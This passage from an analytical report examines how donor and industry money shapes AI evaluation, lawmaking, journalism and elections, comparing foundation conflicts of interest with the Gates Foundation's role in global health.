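METR's terms have still improved quickly. Some of its older agreements required it to submit evaluation reports for a company's approval. The pilot in early 2026 dropped that requirement for the public report, and the October terms also restrict the grounds for redaction.

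### How much do critical findings prove?

METR has published several conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented, and it expected the company to revise the public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

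These findings are evidence against simple capture, in which an evaluator says whatever suits the shareholders. They are stronger evidence than SaferAI's downgrades because they disputed a company's account of its own safety while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. They are weaker evidence against a milder bias, because an evaluator that wanted to keep both its access and its reputation would also publish some criticism, but might phrase it more gently or leave out the most damaging point.

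A companion report shows how much can stay hidden even when an evaluator writes freely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is legitimate, and it also serves Anthropic's shareholders. The company could redact any non-public information from this report, whereas the terms it announced in October limit redactions to narrow categories, so the report isn't a fair test of the new terms.

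METR could at least say that the evidence was missing, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know they are taking the conclusions largely on trust. They wouldn't have known this under the silent exit in the earlier pilot.

Readers also can't tell from published criticism which questions nobody studied. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators named the subjects that their agreement with OpenAI excluded, but most omissions leave no such record. SaferAI's staff may never have considered a criterion on which Anthropic would do badly, and Redwood may have passed over a project that its funder would have found dull.

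The effect of access on wording would be easier to measure. METR wrote private reports for the companies in its pilot and for OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. A reader trusted by METR and the companies, with no stake in any AI company, could compare those reports with the public versions and count which changes protected real secrets and which only spared the company embarrassment.

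## How has technology money entered AI lawmaking and public debate?

An evaluator's findings can change the law only if lawmakers hear about them, understand them and want to act. Donors pay for much of the help lawmakers get with this, including staff, think tank research, journalism and election campaigns. Some critics say that donors who fear AI have spread alarm, or have paid for rules that would protect the largest AI companies from competition. Others say that AI companies and their investors are spending money to avoid regulation.

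### Fellows in Congress and federal agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits people with technical knowledge, mostly of AI or biotechnology, and pays them to work for a year or two in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) incubated the programme in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that by autumn 2023, the three senators leading on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to build advanced AI.

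A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay fellows' salaries. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and called the arrangement a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows. Both were concerned about Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic.

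Stretton also said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That overstates the case against Horizon, because a philanthropy was paying, but it fits another programme fairly well. Later that year, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed six AI fellows in Congress with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

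Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that government lacked technical staff and needed them "to not be overpowered by corporate lobbying". He said he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he added that Horizon refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes, and that fellows and their hosts choose each other and decide what to work on. One early fellow helped run the government's free COVID test programme.

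Congress lacks AI expertise, and companies also try to supply it. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* counts 1,346 AI bills introduced in 48 states in 2026 and describes a Congress that relies on industry briefings and outside fellows. In June 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that a technology industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they met Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. An office that turned down a Horizon fellow might therefore get its advice from someone with a more direct financial interest.

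Horizon fellows have less reason than most grantees to please the original donor. Their funding ends after a year or two, and many then take jobs with the offices that hosted them, so they need to impress their hosts instead. Donors are more likely to have influence through the choice of fellows. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both say they don't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its own interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Even without screening, a programme that grew out of Open Philanthropy's network would presumably attract many applicants who agreed with it.

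The programme has grown considerably since Politico's report. In a job advertisement for 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training another 35. Its funding now comes from more sources but is not much easier to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* finds $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders in tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $14 million, or 47%, came from two organisations that mainly run donor-advised funds, so the public can't tell who recommended those gifts.

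The fellows work for both parties and hold a range of opinions. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and notes that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI. It also reports that some fellows worked on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. One fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, who later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for such chips. Banks's office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. National security hawks also support these controls, so the senator could easily have favoured the bill without the fellow's help.

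### Grants to RAND and CSET

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) depended on one donor from the beginning. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. In 2023, RAND, a much older think tank with many other sources of income, received $5.5 million to study the risks of advanced AI and $10 million to study biosecurity.

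RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who had been CSET's founding director, could decide how to spend both grants within each grant's subject, much as the World Health Organization can with a thematic gift. In September 2023 he also joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. RAND said that it had reviewed the position for conflicts and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee".

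In April 2023, the month of the first grant, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He wrote that it was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND later said the plan wasn't final. The timing is weak evidence that the grant produced the plan. Alstott had probably been working on something so detailed for a while, though he may have known the money was coming.

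RAND and CSET both say that their funders don't control their conclusions. There is good evidence that RAND influenced the government. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI. It is much less clear whether Open Philanthropy influenced RAND, because a donor can make an expert more prominent without changing the expert's beliefs.

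Some critics worried more about the topics that received little attention. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written a White House document on AI and civil rights, thought Congress had so little time for technology that it might act only once. RAND answered that analysts could discuss catastrophic and immediate risks together. If Venkatasubramanian was right, RAND's answer doesn't address his concern, because it is lawmakers who lack time, not analysts. But nobody has shown that Congress would have passed a privacy or anti-bias law if these donors had stayed away.

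### Money for journalism

Donors who worry about AI also pay for some of the journalism about it. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) questions the independence of groups that warn about AI's possible harms. The Tarbell Center, which funds fellowships for journalists who cover AI, is among the organisations involved in this dispute. Readers have reason to want donors' ties to Anthropic disclosed, but those ties don't show that the donors changed any article.

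The AI news site Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. In November 2026 it published a story about Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns for less regulation of AI. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reported that a company filing in Utah listed three directors, two of them senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm founded by Donald Trump's AI adviser David Sacks. Sacks has publicly attacked Coefficient, so the site's funder might have enjoyed the story. That matters little for the story's accuracy, since anyone can read the filing, but it matters more for which groups a news site decides to investigate. One test is whether Transformer looks as hard at groups with Anthropic money. Its long report on where Anthropic employees might give their fortunes suggests that it does so at least sometimes.

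### Election money

American campaign law makes some of this money easier to follow by requiring super PACs to name their donors. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. But the large AI networks also use 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which can keep their donors' names private.

| Group | Known backers | Money raised or promised | What it seeks |
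|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman | More than $140 million by April 2026 | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws |
| Public First Action and affiliates | Anthropic ($40 million), its chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) | $80 million by the end of June 2026 | Safety rules for the most powerful models, and chip export controls |
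| Innovation Council Action | Unknown | A claimed $100 million | Trump's AI agenda, with less "red tape" |
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition | OpenAI alone, as of April 2026 | $10 million pledged | Child safety rules for AI in California |

Leading the Future began in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. The total in the table comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), a spokesperson for the network said its purpose was to build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". The network also has a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which doesn't disclose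 its donors, according to the writer Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed.

Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. When Anthropic made its first $20 million donation to Public First in February 2026, it said that large sums were already going to opponents of AI safeguards and that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" (Anthropic, 2026). It wanted developers of the most powerful models to be more open about risks, and it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something stronger. In July it gave another $20 million and also called for compulsory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block dangerous models (Anthropic, 2026).

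The July announcement also says that neither donation may be used to influence the election of any candidate, a limit the February announcement didn't mention. An earmarked gift for polio can free an agency's own money for other work, and this limit has the same weakness. By the end of April 2026, Public First Action had given at least $7.5 million to two super PACs. Anthropic's money may have paid for none of this, but a group with $20 million for public education can spend more of its other income on elections.

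The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. Bores ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's target lost to someone who did not share its views either. Public First's candidate lost even though it spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

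Neither network did well in November. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans whom either network supported also lost. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, but Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, mostly in competitive races. Stan puts Leading the Future's general election spending at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, where a win is weak evidence that the money had an effect.

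Election results do not always show the main effect of this spending. According to Sledge, the AI networks copied the cryptocurrency industry, which amassed a very large fund, punished some candidates and rewarded others. A legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against the co-author of an AI law might decide not to write one. A politician who received support may also gain influence over policy later. Goldstein (2026), in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*, reports that members of a Democratic commission on AI had received outsized support of this kind. This is a reason to watch the commission's proposals, but the networks may have backed these members for views they already held.

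Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given to political groups before the midterms. That is almost a third of what Coefficient had given to AI safety in about a decade. The report treats Anthropic and OpenAI as one industry. Both have a financial interest in how governments regulate AI, but the people and groups they fund often want opposite laws.

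### Groups that leave out their backers

Innovation Council Action announced itself in March 2026 with a claimed $100 million and an endorsement from Sacks. Its founder, Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, told Fox News in *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* that it would support policymakers who stood with the president and "hold accountable the ones who don't". By June it had achieved little, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*, which mentions a defunct PAC and an unsuccessful YouTube video. Nobody outside the group knows who its donors are, so outsiders cannot tell what the donors would gain or whether the $100 million exists.

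OpenAI's role in the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition became public, but some of the coalition's allies learned of it late. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill to protect children who use chatbots. The founder of Common Sense Media, a sponsor of the bill, then filed a ballot measure to restore its protections, and OpenAI filed a competing one. In January 2026 the two agreed on a joint measure. Several advocacy groups objected that it would shield AI companies from liability and weaken age checks. Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature, where the coalition was meant to support their effort.

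In March the coalition asked child safety groups to endorse its priorities. Some said they hadn't known how deeply OpenAI was involved, and at least two withdrew when they found out. These groups had lent their reputations to a company without knowing it, and a lawmaker who saw their names might have mistaken a corporate campaign for an independent one. Bertrand and colleagues identified the same problem in companies' gifts to nonprofits that comment on federal rules. The San Francisco Standard called the coalition's priorities vague but fairly uncontroversial, so they weren't necessarily bad policy.

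### Did donors manufacture the alarm about AI?

In November 2025 Sacks accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of manufacturing public distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. She put these donors' spending at more than $1 billion and called the result a top-down movement.

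The money does come from a small number of donors, and $1 billion is plausible because Coefficient alone had spent $580 million. But the total includes money for studying and reducing the risk as well as publicising it. A grant to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon isn't propaganda, even if the results are frightening.

Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion is weak. He cited polls in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries also differ in their media, their economies and what people feel free to tell a pollster. A better test would compare Americans' views before and after the spending, or compare people who had seen the campaigns with similar people who hadn't.

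People's fears also fit his theory poorly. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. A year later, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes much of the political backlash to data centres. Safety donors could have made people more suspicious of AI companies in general, but they don't seem to have chosen the issues that moved voters.

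Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Sacks's own interests deserve the same scrutiny. He founded an investment firm whose executives help direct a group that campaigns against AI regulation. If the firm owns shares in AI companies, he has a financial reason to dismiss warnings about them, although he may sincerely believe the warnings are wrong.

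### What would each side's donors gain?

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the companies it is supposed to control. Raji argued that licensing would have this effect, because only a few companies could afford to comply. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but not smaller developers, because those developers build less dangerous systems.

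Both could be right. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million, so the rule would protect the larger company. If lawmakers exempt companies that earn less than $500 million, the small company pays nothing. But a company that has just reached $500 million pays 4% of its revenue, forty times the rate for the $20 billion company. The exemption protects start-ups but still burdens the companies most likely to become serious rivals.

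Anthropic's proposals include a similar exemption, but the company says they would bring it more scrutiny. Independent testing and powers to block a release would do so, and could cost Anthropic a great deal. But in July the company also asked for tighter chip export controls and for measures against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. Both would hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors rather than bring Anthropic more scrutiny. There may be good security reasons for these policies, but they are the proposals where the company's safety argument is hardest to separate from its financial interest.

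The benefit to Leading the Future's donors is more straightforward. Light regulation would save AI companies money and let them release products sooner, and one national law would spare them from complying with many different state laws. But the donors would lose money if weak rules allowed an accident that turned the public against AI. They might also sincerely think that delay would lead to deaths or give China an advantage. Like Moskovitz, they still have a conflict of interest.

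### Which came first, the position or the money?

Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET came two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so a wish to raise the value of those shares can't explain it. Muehlhauser traces his own fears about AI to 2010. Timing doesn't rule out a financial motive for the later grants, because by 2023 Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic, although he promised that any returns would go back into philanthropy.

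Anthropic has had a commercial interest in AI policy since it was founded, so there is no record of its views from before it had that interest. In June 2023 its co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", but by July 2026 the company wanted governments to have a way to block dangerous models. This change might be a reasonable response to more capable models, which Anthropic says had found thousands of serious software flaws, but it would also suit a company that had grown rich enough to afford strict rules.

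Andreessen, a donor to Leading the Future, argued in print in 2023 that companies should be free to build AI as fast as they could. He therefore held this position before the 2026 election, but as a technology investor he already had money at stake. The position of OpenAI's leaders is less clear. Sam Altman, its chief executive, urged Congress to adopt licensing in 2023, whereas Brockman later became one of the main donors to a network that wants light regulation. Brockman gave his own money and may never have agreed with Altman. The order of events is less favourable to OpenAI in the case of the California coalition, because it proposed its own child safety measure only after Common Sense Media had proposed one.

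### Has anyone acted against a donor's interest?

RAND is the clearest example on the safety side. In 2023, Moskovitz held Anthropic shares and was funding RAND through Open Philanthropy, while RAND's Alstott and Matheny both promoted licensing. Anthropic's co-founder publicly opposed licensing at the time, so their position doesn't fit the idea that Moskovitz's money made RAND serve Anthropic. It fits the capture charge against OpenAI slightly better, because Altman supported licensing, but Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI with a grant and received no shares for it.

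Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, while Brockman opposed him. Employees who own OpenAI shares would profit from lighter regulation, yet some of them gave money to elect a candidate who favors regulation. Anthropic's employees mostly gave in line with their chief executive. This could reflect shared beliefs, financial interest or both, and it somewhat supports the worry that their charitable giving will follow the same pattern.

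Neither campaign network is known to have defied its main donors. This is unsurprising, because donors set up such groups to argue for a position. The public can reasonably expect only that they make accurate claims and disclose who funds them. Think tanks and congressional fellows should meet a higher standard because they claim to offer independent advice.

The politicians the networks supported should meet a still higher standard, and their votes will be public. If Congress votes on overriding state AI laws, researchers could compare the votes of members Leading the Future supported with those of colleagues who had expressed the same views beforehand but received nothing. They could do the same for Public First's candidates. A difference in voting between otherwise similar members would be much better evidence of influence than the amount either network spent.

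## How far do the lessons of global health carry over to AI?

Researchers have measured donors' influence mostly outside AI, and the best-documented case of an institution coming to depend on philanthropy is in global health. Some AI donors themselves compare the two fields. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, now runs the OpenAI Foundation's grants for "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with AI's risks. He is using a memoir of the campaign against smallpox as a guidebook, according to the technology news site Sources.

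### Foundations that own shares in what they might criticise

The Gates Foundation's investments are the closest parallel to an AI fortune that pays for scrutiny of AI. Stuckler, Basu and McKee (2011) examined the shareholdings, boards and grants of five large American foundations in *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships*. In 2010 the trust that holds the Gates Foundation's money owned $620 million of shares in McDonald's and $510 million in Coca-Cola. Half of its share portfolio was in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, whose largest investment was Coca-Cola.

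The foundation also gave $7.5 million to a project that helped mango and passion fruit farmers sell to Coca-Cola. Less than 3% of its global health spending went to chronic diseases, including some that sugary drinks can worsen. Stuckler and colleagues called such ties potential conflicts of interest, but acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether any had affected a decision.

The fruit grant, at least, was probably not a way to make money. Counting the shares it held through Berkshire, the trust owned about 0.7% of Coca-Cola, so the project would have had to add more than $1 billion to the company's value before the trust recovered its $7.5 million. It is harder to rule out that the foundation was reluctant to fund campaigns against a partner's products. But other donors neglected chronic disease almost as much, so the shares are probably not the main reason the foundation did.

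The foundation responds to such concerns by keeping investment and grantmaking apart, so the trust manages the money and the foundation gives it away. The Gates Foundation's governing principles give its board no authority over the trust's investments, and its staff can see only what the trust has to publish. Bill Gates is the exception, because he is the trust's trustee and also sits on the foundation's board. The separation therefore protects a grant officer's judgement better than that of Gates, who has the most power over both bodies. It also hasn't removed the holdings. In the third quarter of 2026 the trust still owned $671 million of shares in Coca-Cola FEMSA, a large Coca-Cola bottler, according to HoldingsIntel, which tracks share filings.

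The OpenAI Foundation has far more at stake. It started 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with OpenAI shares and rights to shares that its tax filing valued at $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* names the safety of AI models as one of four areas the foundation will fund first, and calls for independent institutions to evaluate the models. The foundation could therefore end up paying the people who judge a company it holds shares in. The comparison below uses the Gates trust's 2008 assets and OpenAI's $850 billion valuation from May 2026.

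| | Gates Foundation and Coca-Cola, 2010 | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company | About 0.7% | About 26% |
| Share of the foundation's assets | About 3% | Nearly all |
| Loss if the company's value falls by 1% | About $8 million | About $2.2 billion |
| Who had a role on both sides | Bill and Melinda Gates | Nine of the foundation's 11 directors |

A harsh evaluation that delayed one model could easily lower OpenAI's value by 1%. That drop would cost the foundation about twice what it plans to give away in 2026.

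OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, presents the foundation's financial tie to the company as an advantage, because the foundation will have more to give if the company does well (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026)). That is true, but the same tie creates the conflict of interest.

State regulators imposed some protections when OpenAI restructured. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security, and a committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. The Gates arrangement has no protections as strong on paper. But these protections cover decisions by the company's board and the safety committee, and don't mention which outside evaluators receive grants. The foundation's directors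 have a general duty to serve its mission when they choose grantees, and most of them also help run the company.

Delaware required the OpenAI Foundation to have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board (Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)). It has exactly two, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of how well OpenAI has kept its promises. The second, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026.

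### Fortunes made in the field they fund

Bill Gates grew rich from software, and a decision about polio vaccines has no obvious effect on Microsoft. The Gates Foundation Trust also sold its last Microsoft shares in early 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Bill Gates's Full Microsoft Exit Shouldn't Have Come as a Surprise*. WHO's experience therefore shows what happens when an institution depends on a donor's priorities but there is little reason to suspect that the donor profits. Donors with AI equity have a financial interest as well, so the WHO case may understate the risk in AI.

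A donor's career can shape their views even if they own no shares. *Corporate practices and health* describes Gates's belief that patents drive medical innovation, a belief that campaigners for cheaper medicines have criticised. Someone who made a fortune from intellectual property might find that belief natural.

Some older health foundations resemble the AI donors more closely. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation ran programmes to help people stop smoking while it held more than $800 million of shares in Johnson & Johnson, a leading maker of products for people trying to quit. The shares gave the foundation a reason to help people quit, but also a reason to prefer products to other remedies, such as higher tobacco taxes. Stuckler and colleagues don't show that the foundation did prefer products.

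The same thing could happen in AI. Zaremba wants the OpenAI Foundation to strengthen defences against hackers and points out that AI models, which OpenAI sells, can find and repair software flaws. The foundation could sincerely support better security and still favour defences that use more AI over limits on the models that make attacks easier. One check is whether grantees can buy from OpenAI's rivals. Community groups that receive the foundation's grants can already use any AI tool or none, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

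California's health insurers offer a precedent for separating a foundation more fully from the company its wealth comes from. When nonprofit insurers there became for-profit companies in the 1990s, their charitable assets went to new foundations with separate boards, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. But those foundations were not meant to control the insurers. The OpenAI Foundation's control over OpenAI is supposed to be a safety measure, and complete separation would remove it.

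### AI has no World Health Organization

WHO's members vote on a programme, so a researcher can compare what they approved with what donors paid for. AI policy has no such programme. Governments, companies and nonprofits each set their own priorities, so a donor who wanted to control the agenda would have to influence many organisations.

This makes complete capture less likely, but it also removes some protections. WHO has small compulsory dues to fall back on and a public budget that shows which subjects are short of money. An AI think tank that loses its main donor has no member states to ask for money, and no assembly will notice if nobody is studying an important question.

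Global health is also less centralised than the WHO case suggests. *The role of global health partnerships in vaccine equity* (Nunes, McKee and Howard, 2024) reviewed 68 articles about partnerships that develop or deliver vaccines. A recurring criticism was that foundations had gained influence through these partnerships while WHO lost authority. The vaccine alliance Gavi, for example, began in 2000 with a 16-member board outside the UN's control. The Gates Foundation had a permanent seat, while the governments of all low- and middle-income countries shared two rotating ones. Donors can gain influence this way, by building new institutions outside an existing one. AI policy, where donors helped start many of the main groups, looks more like this network than like WHO.

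National AI safety institutes are the nearest equivalent to WHO, and they could come to depend on donors in a similar way. Founders Pledge, a donor adviser, argues that regulators have the authority to test advanced models but not yet the means to do it well, and it pays outside groups to help fill the gap. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a research fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute, according to Business Today (2026). One gift doesn't make a government institute dependent, so the share of each institute's work that relies on gifts is the figure to watch.

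### Success that nobody can count

Health donors can find out whether some of their programmes work, and a donor who dislikes a result would have to challenge the data behind it. For example, one study in the review by Nunes and colleagues estimated that Gavi's support had raised coverage with a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough by 12.0% by 2016 (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 17.5%).

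An AI safety donor has much less evidence of whether a programme works than a global health donor does. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and a programme halves it, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe rises from 90% to 95%. A donor who at first thought the programme was equally likely to work or do nothing should, after ten years without a catastrophe, raise their estimate that it works only from 50% to 51%.

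AI safety donors can measure intermediate results, such as whether a new method makes a model less deceptive in tests. Vaccine coverage is an intermediate result too, but researchers have good evidence that vaccines prevent deaths. Nobody has comparable evidence about how much a better test score reduces the risk of catastrophe. For the most extreme dangers, then, what counts as success depends more on the donor's judgement, and a bias in that judgement could go unnoticed for longer.

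Deaths are also hard to count, which weakens the contrast between global health and AI. *Navigating uncertainties of death* (Suwalowska, Kingori and Parker, 2023) cites an estimate that 60% of deaths in the Global South happen at home, often without a doctor to establish the cause, compared with 27% in rich countries. To help improve the data, the Gates Foundation set up a $75 million programme that takes tissue samples from children who have died, and gave $105 million to create an institute that estimates deaths and disability around the world. AI donors likewise pay for many of the tests used to judge AI safety. In both fields, this funding is a good reason for researchers without the donor's money to repeat the measurements, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

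### Donors who arrived first

When the Gates Foundation began funding WHO, the organisation had been setting its own priorities for half a century. Much of AI safety had no such history, and a donor who pays for work that nobody else would fund doesn't displace a government's plan for it. Coefficient Giving made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, but the leading AI companies didn't set up a joint fund for outside safety research until late 2023. That fund had just over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*).

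Other people did have plans, however. Some researchers feared that talk of extinction would push bias and privacy off Congress's agenda, and their complaint was closer to the charge against WHO's donors.

The argument that donors came first also weakens as the field grows, because the groups that early donors built now have agendas that newer donors could displace. The OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants within a few months of starting its resilience programme. That is 17% to 29% of philanthropic spending on AI safety and security in 2024, by Coefficient's rough estimate, though some of the money is for biosecurity and young people. The foundation plans to spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research over the coming years.

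Zaremba describes the aim as making sure society's ability to harness AI grows as fast as the technology. This largely takes the technology's growth for granted. If groups that now study whether to slow AI down switched to helping society adapt to it because the OpenAI Foundation funded that work, the foundation would have captured their agenda.

### People missing from both kinds of decision

Stuckler and colleagues recommended that foundations include their intended beneficiaries in decisions about grants and investments. The fruit farmers, for instance, could have told the Gates Foundation whether they wanted Coca-Cola as a buyer. Health donors still send most of their money through organisations in richer countries. In *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?*, Vota (2026) cites an analysis of American grants for international causes, in which about 13% of the money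 reached groups registered in the country where they worked.

The new AI philanthropy started even closer to home. In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's community fund gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in the United States. The foundation has since joined the Rockefeller Foundation in offering another $50 million to cities anywhere in the world. These grants help people use AI, but they don't give anyone abroad a say in which safety research the foundation funds or which rules its grantees propose. California's conditions for the foundation don't reserve a seat for people abroad, so they have less formal representation there than poorer countries had on Gavi's first board.

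It is also harder to decide who should fill such a seat. A vaccine programme can consult parents in the districts where it works, but an AI catastrophe could affect almost anyone, so a donor can easily claim to speak for humanity without consulting anyone.

### Which lessons transfer?

The last column of the table rates confidence that each lesson applies to AI, which can differ from the strength of the evidence in health.

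| Lesson | What it rests on in health | Do its conditions hold in AI? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dominant donor shapes which subjects get attention | The Gates Foundation's polio grants to WHO | Yes, wherever one donor pays for most of a group's work | High |
| A donor's investments can conflict with its grants | Food and drink shares in the Gates trust | Yes, and the stakes are much larger | High that the conflict exists; low that it has changed any grant |
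| Separating investment staff from grant staff leaves the founder conflicted | Bill Gates's role in both bodies | Yes, for any founder who keeps both roles | High |
| Earmarked gifts displace an institution's own priorities | WHO's flexible money subsidising donors' projects, by an unknown amount | Partly; early donors often had little to displace, but newer ones have more | Low |
| Essential work can come to rely on temporary money | Polio staff who also do other health work | Yes, if evaluators or public institutes rely on gifts tied to share prices | Medium to high |
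| Good evidence helps experts resist a donor | WHO's review of malaria treatments | For tests that others can repeat, but hardly at all for forecasts of catastrophe | Medium |
| The people affected have little say | Gavi's first board; the small share of grants that reaches local groups | Yes, and it is harder to identify who should represent them | High |

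## What do disclosure and recusal rules achieve?

Donors and grantees who want to keep working together despite a conflict of interest usually turn to disclosure or recusal, both of which are much easier than finding another donor. Disclosure leaves the conflict in place and relies on readers to take it into account. Recusal removes the conflicted person from a decision, which works only if someone without a similar conflict can make it instead.

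### What a useful disclosure contains

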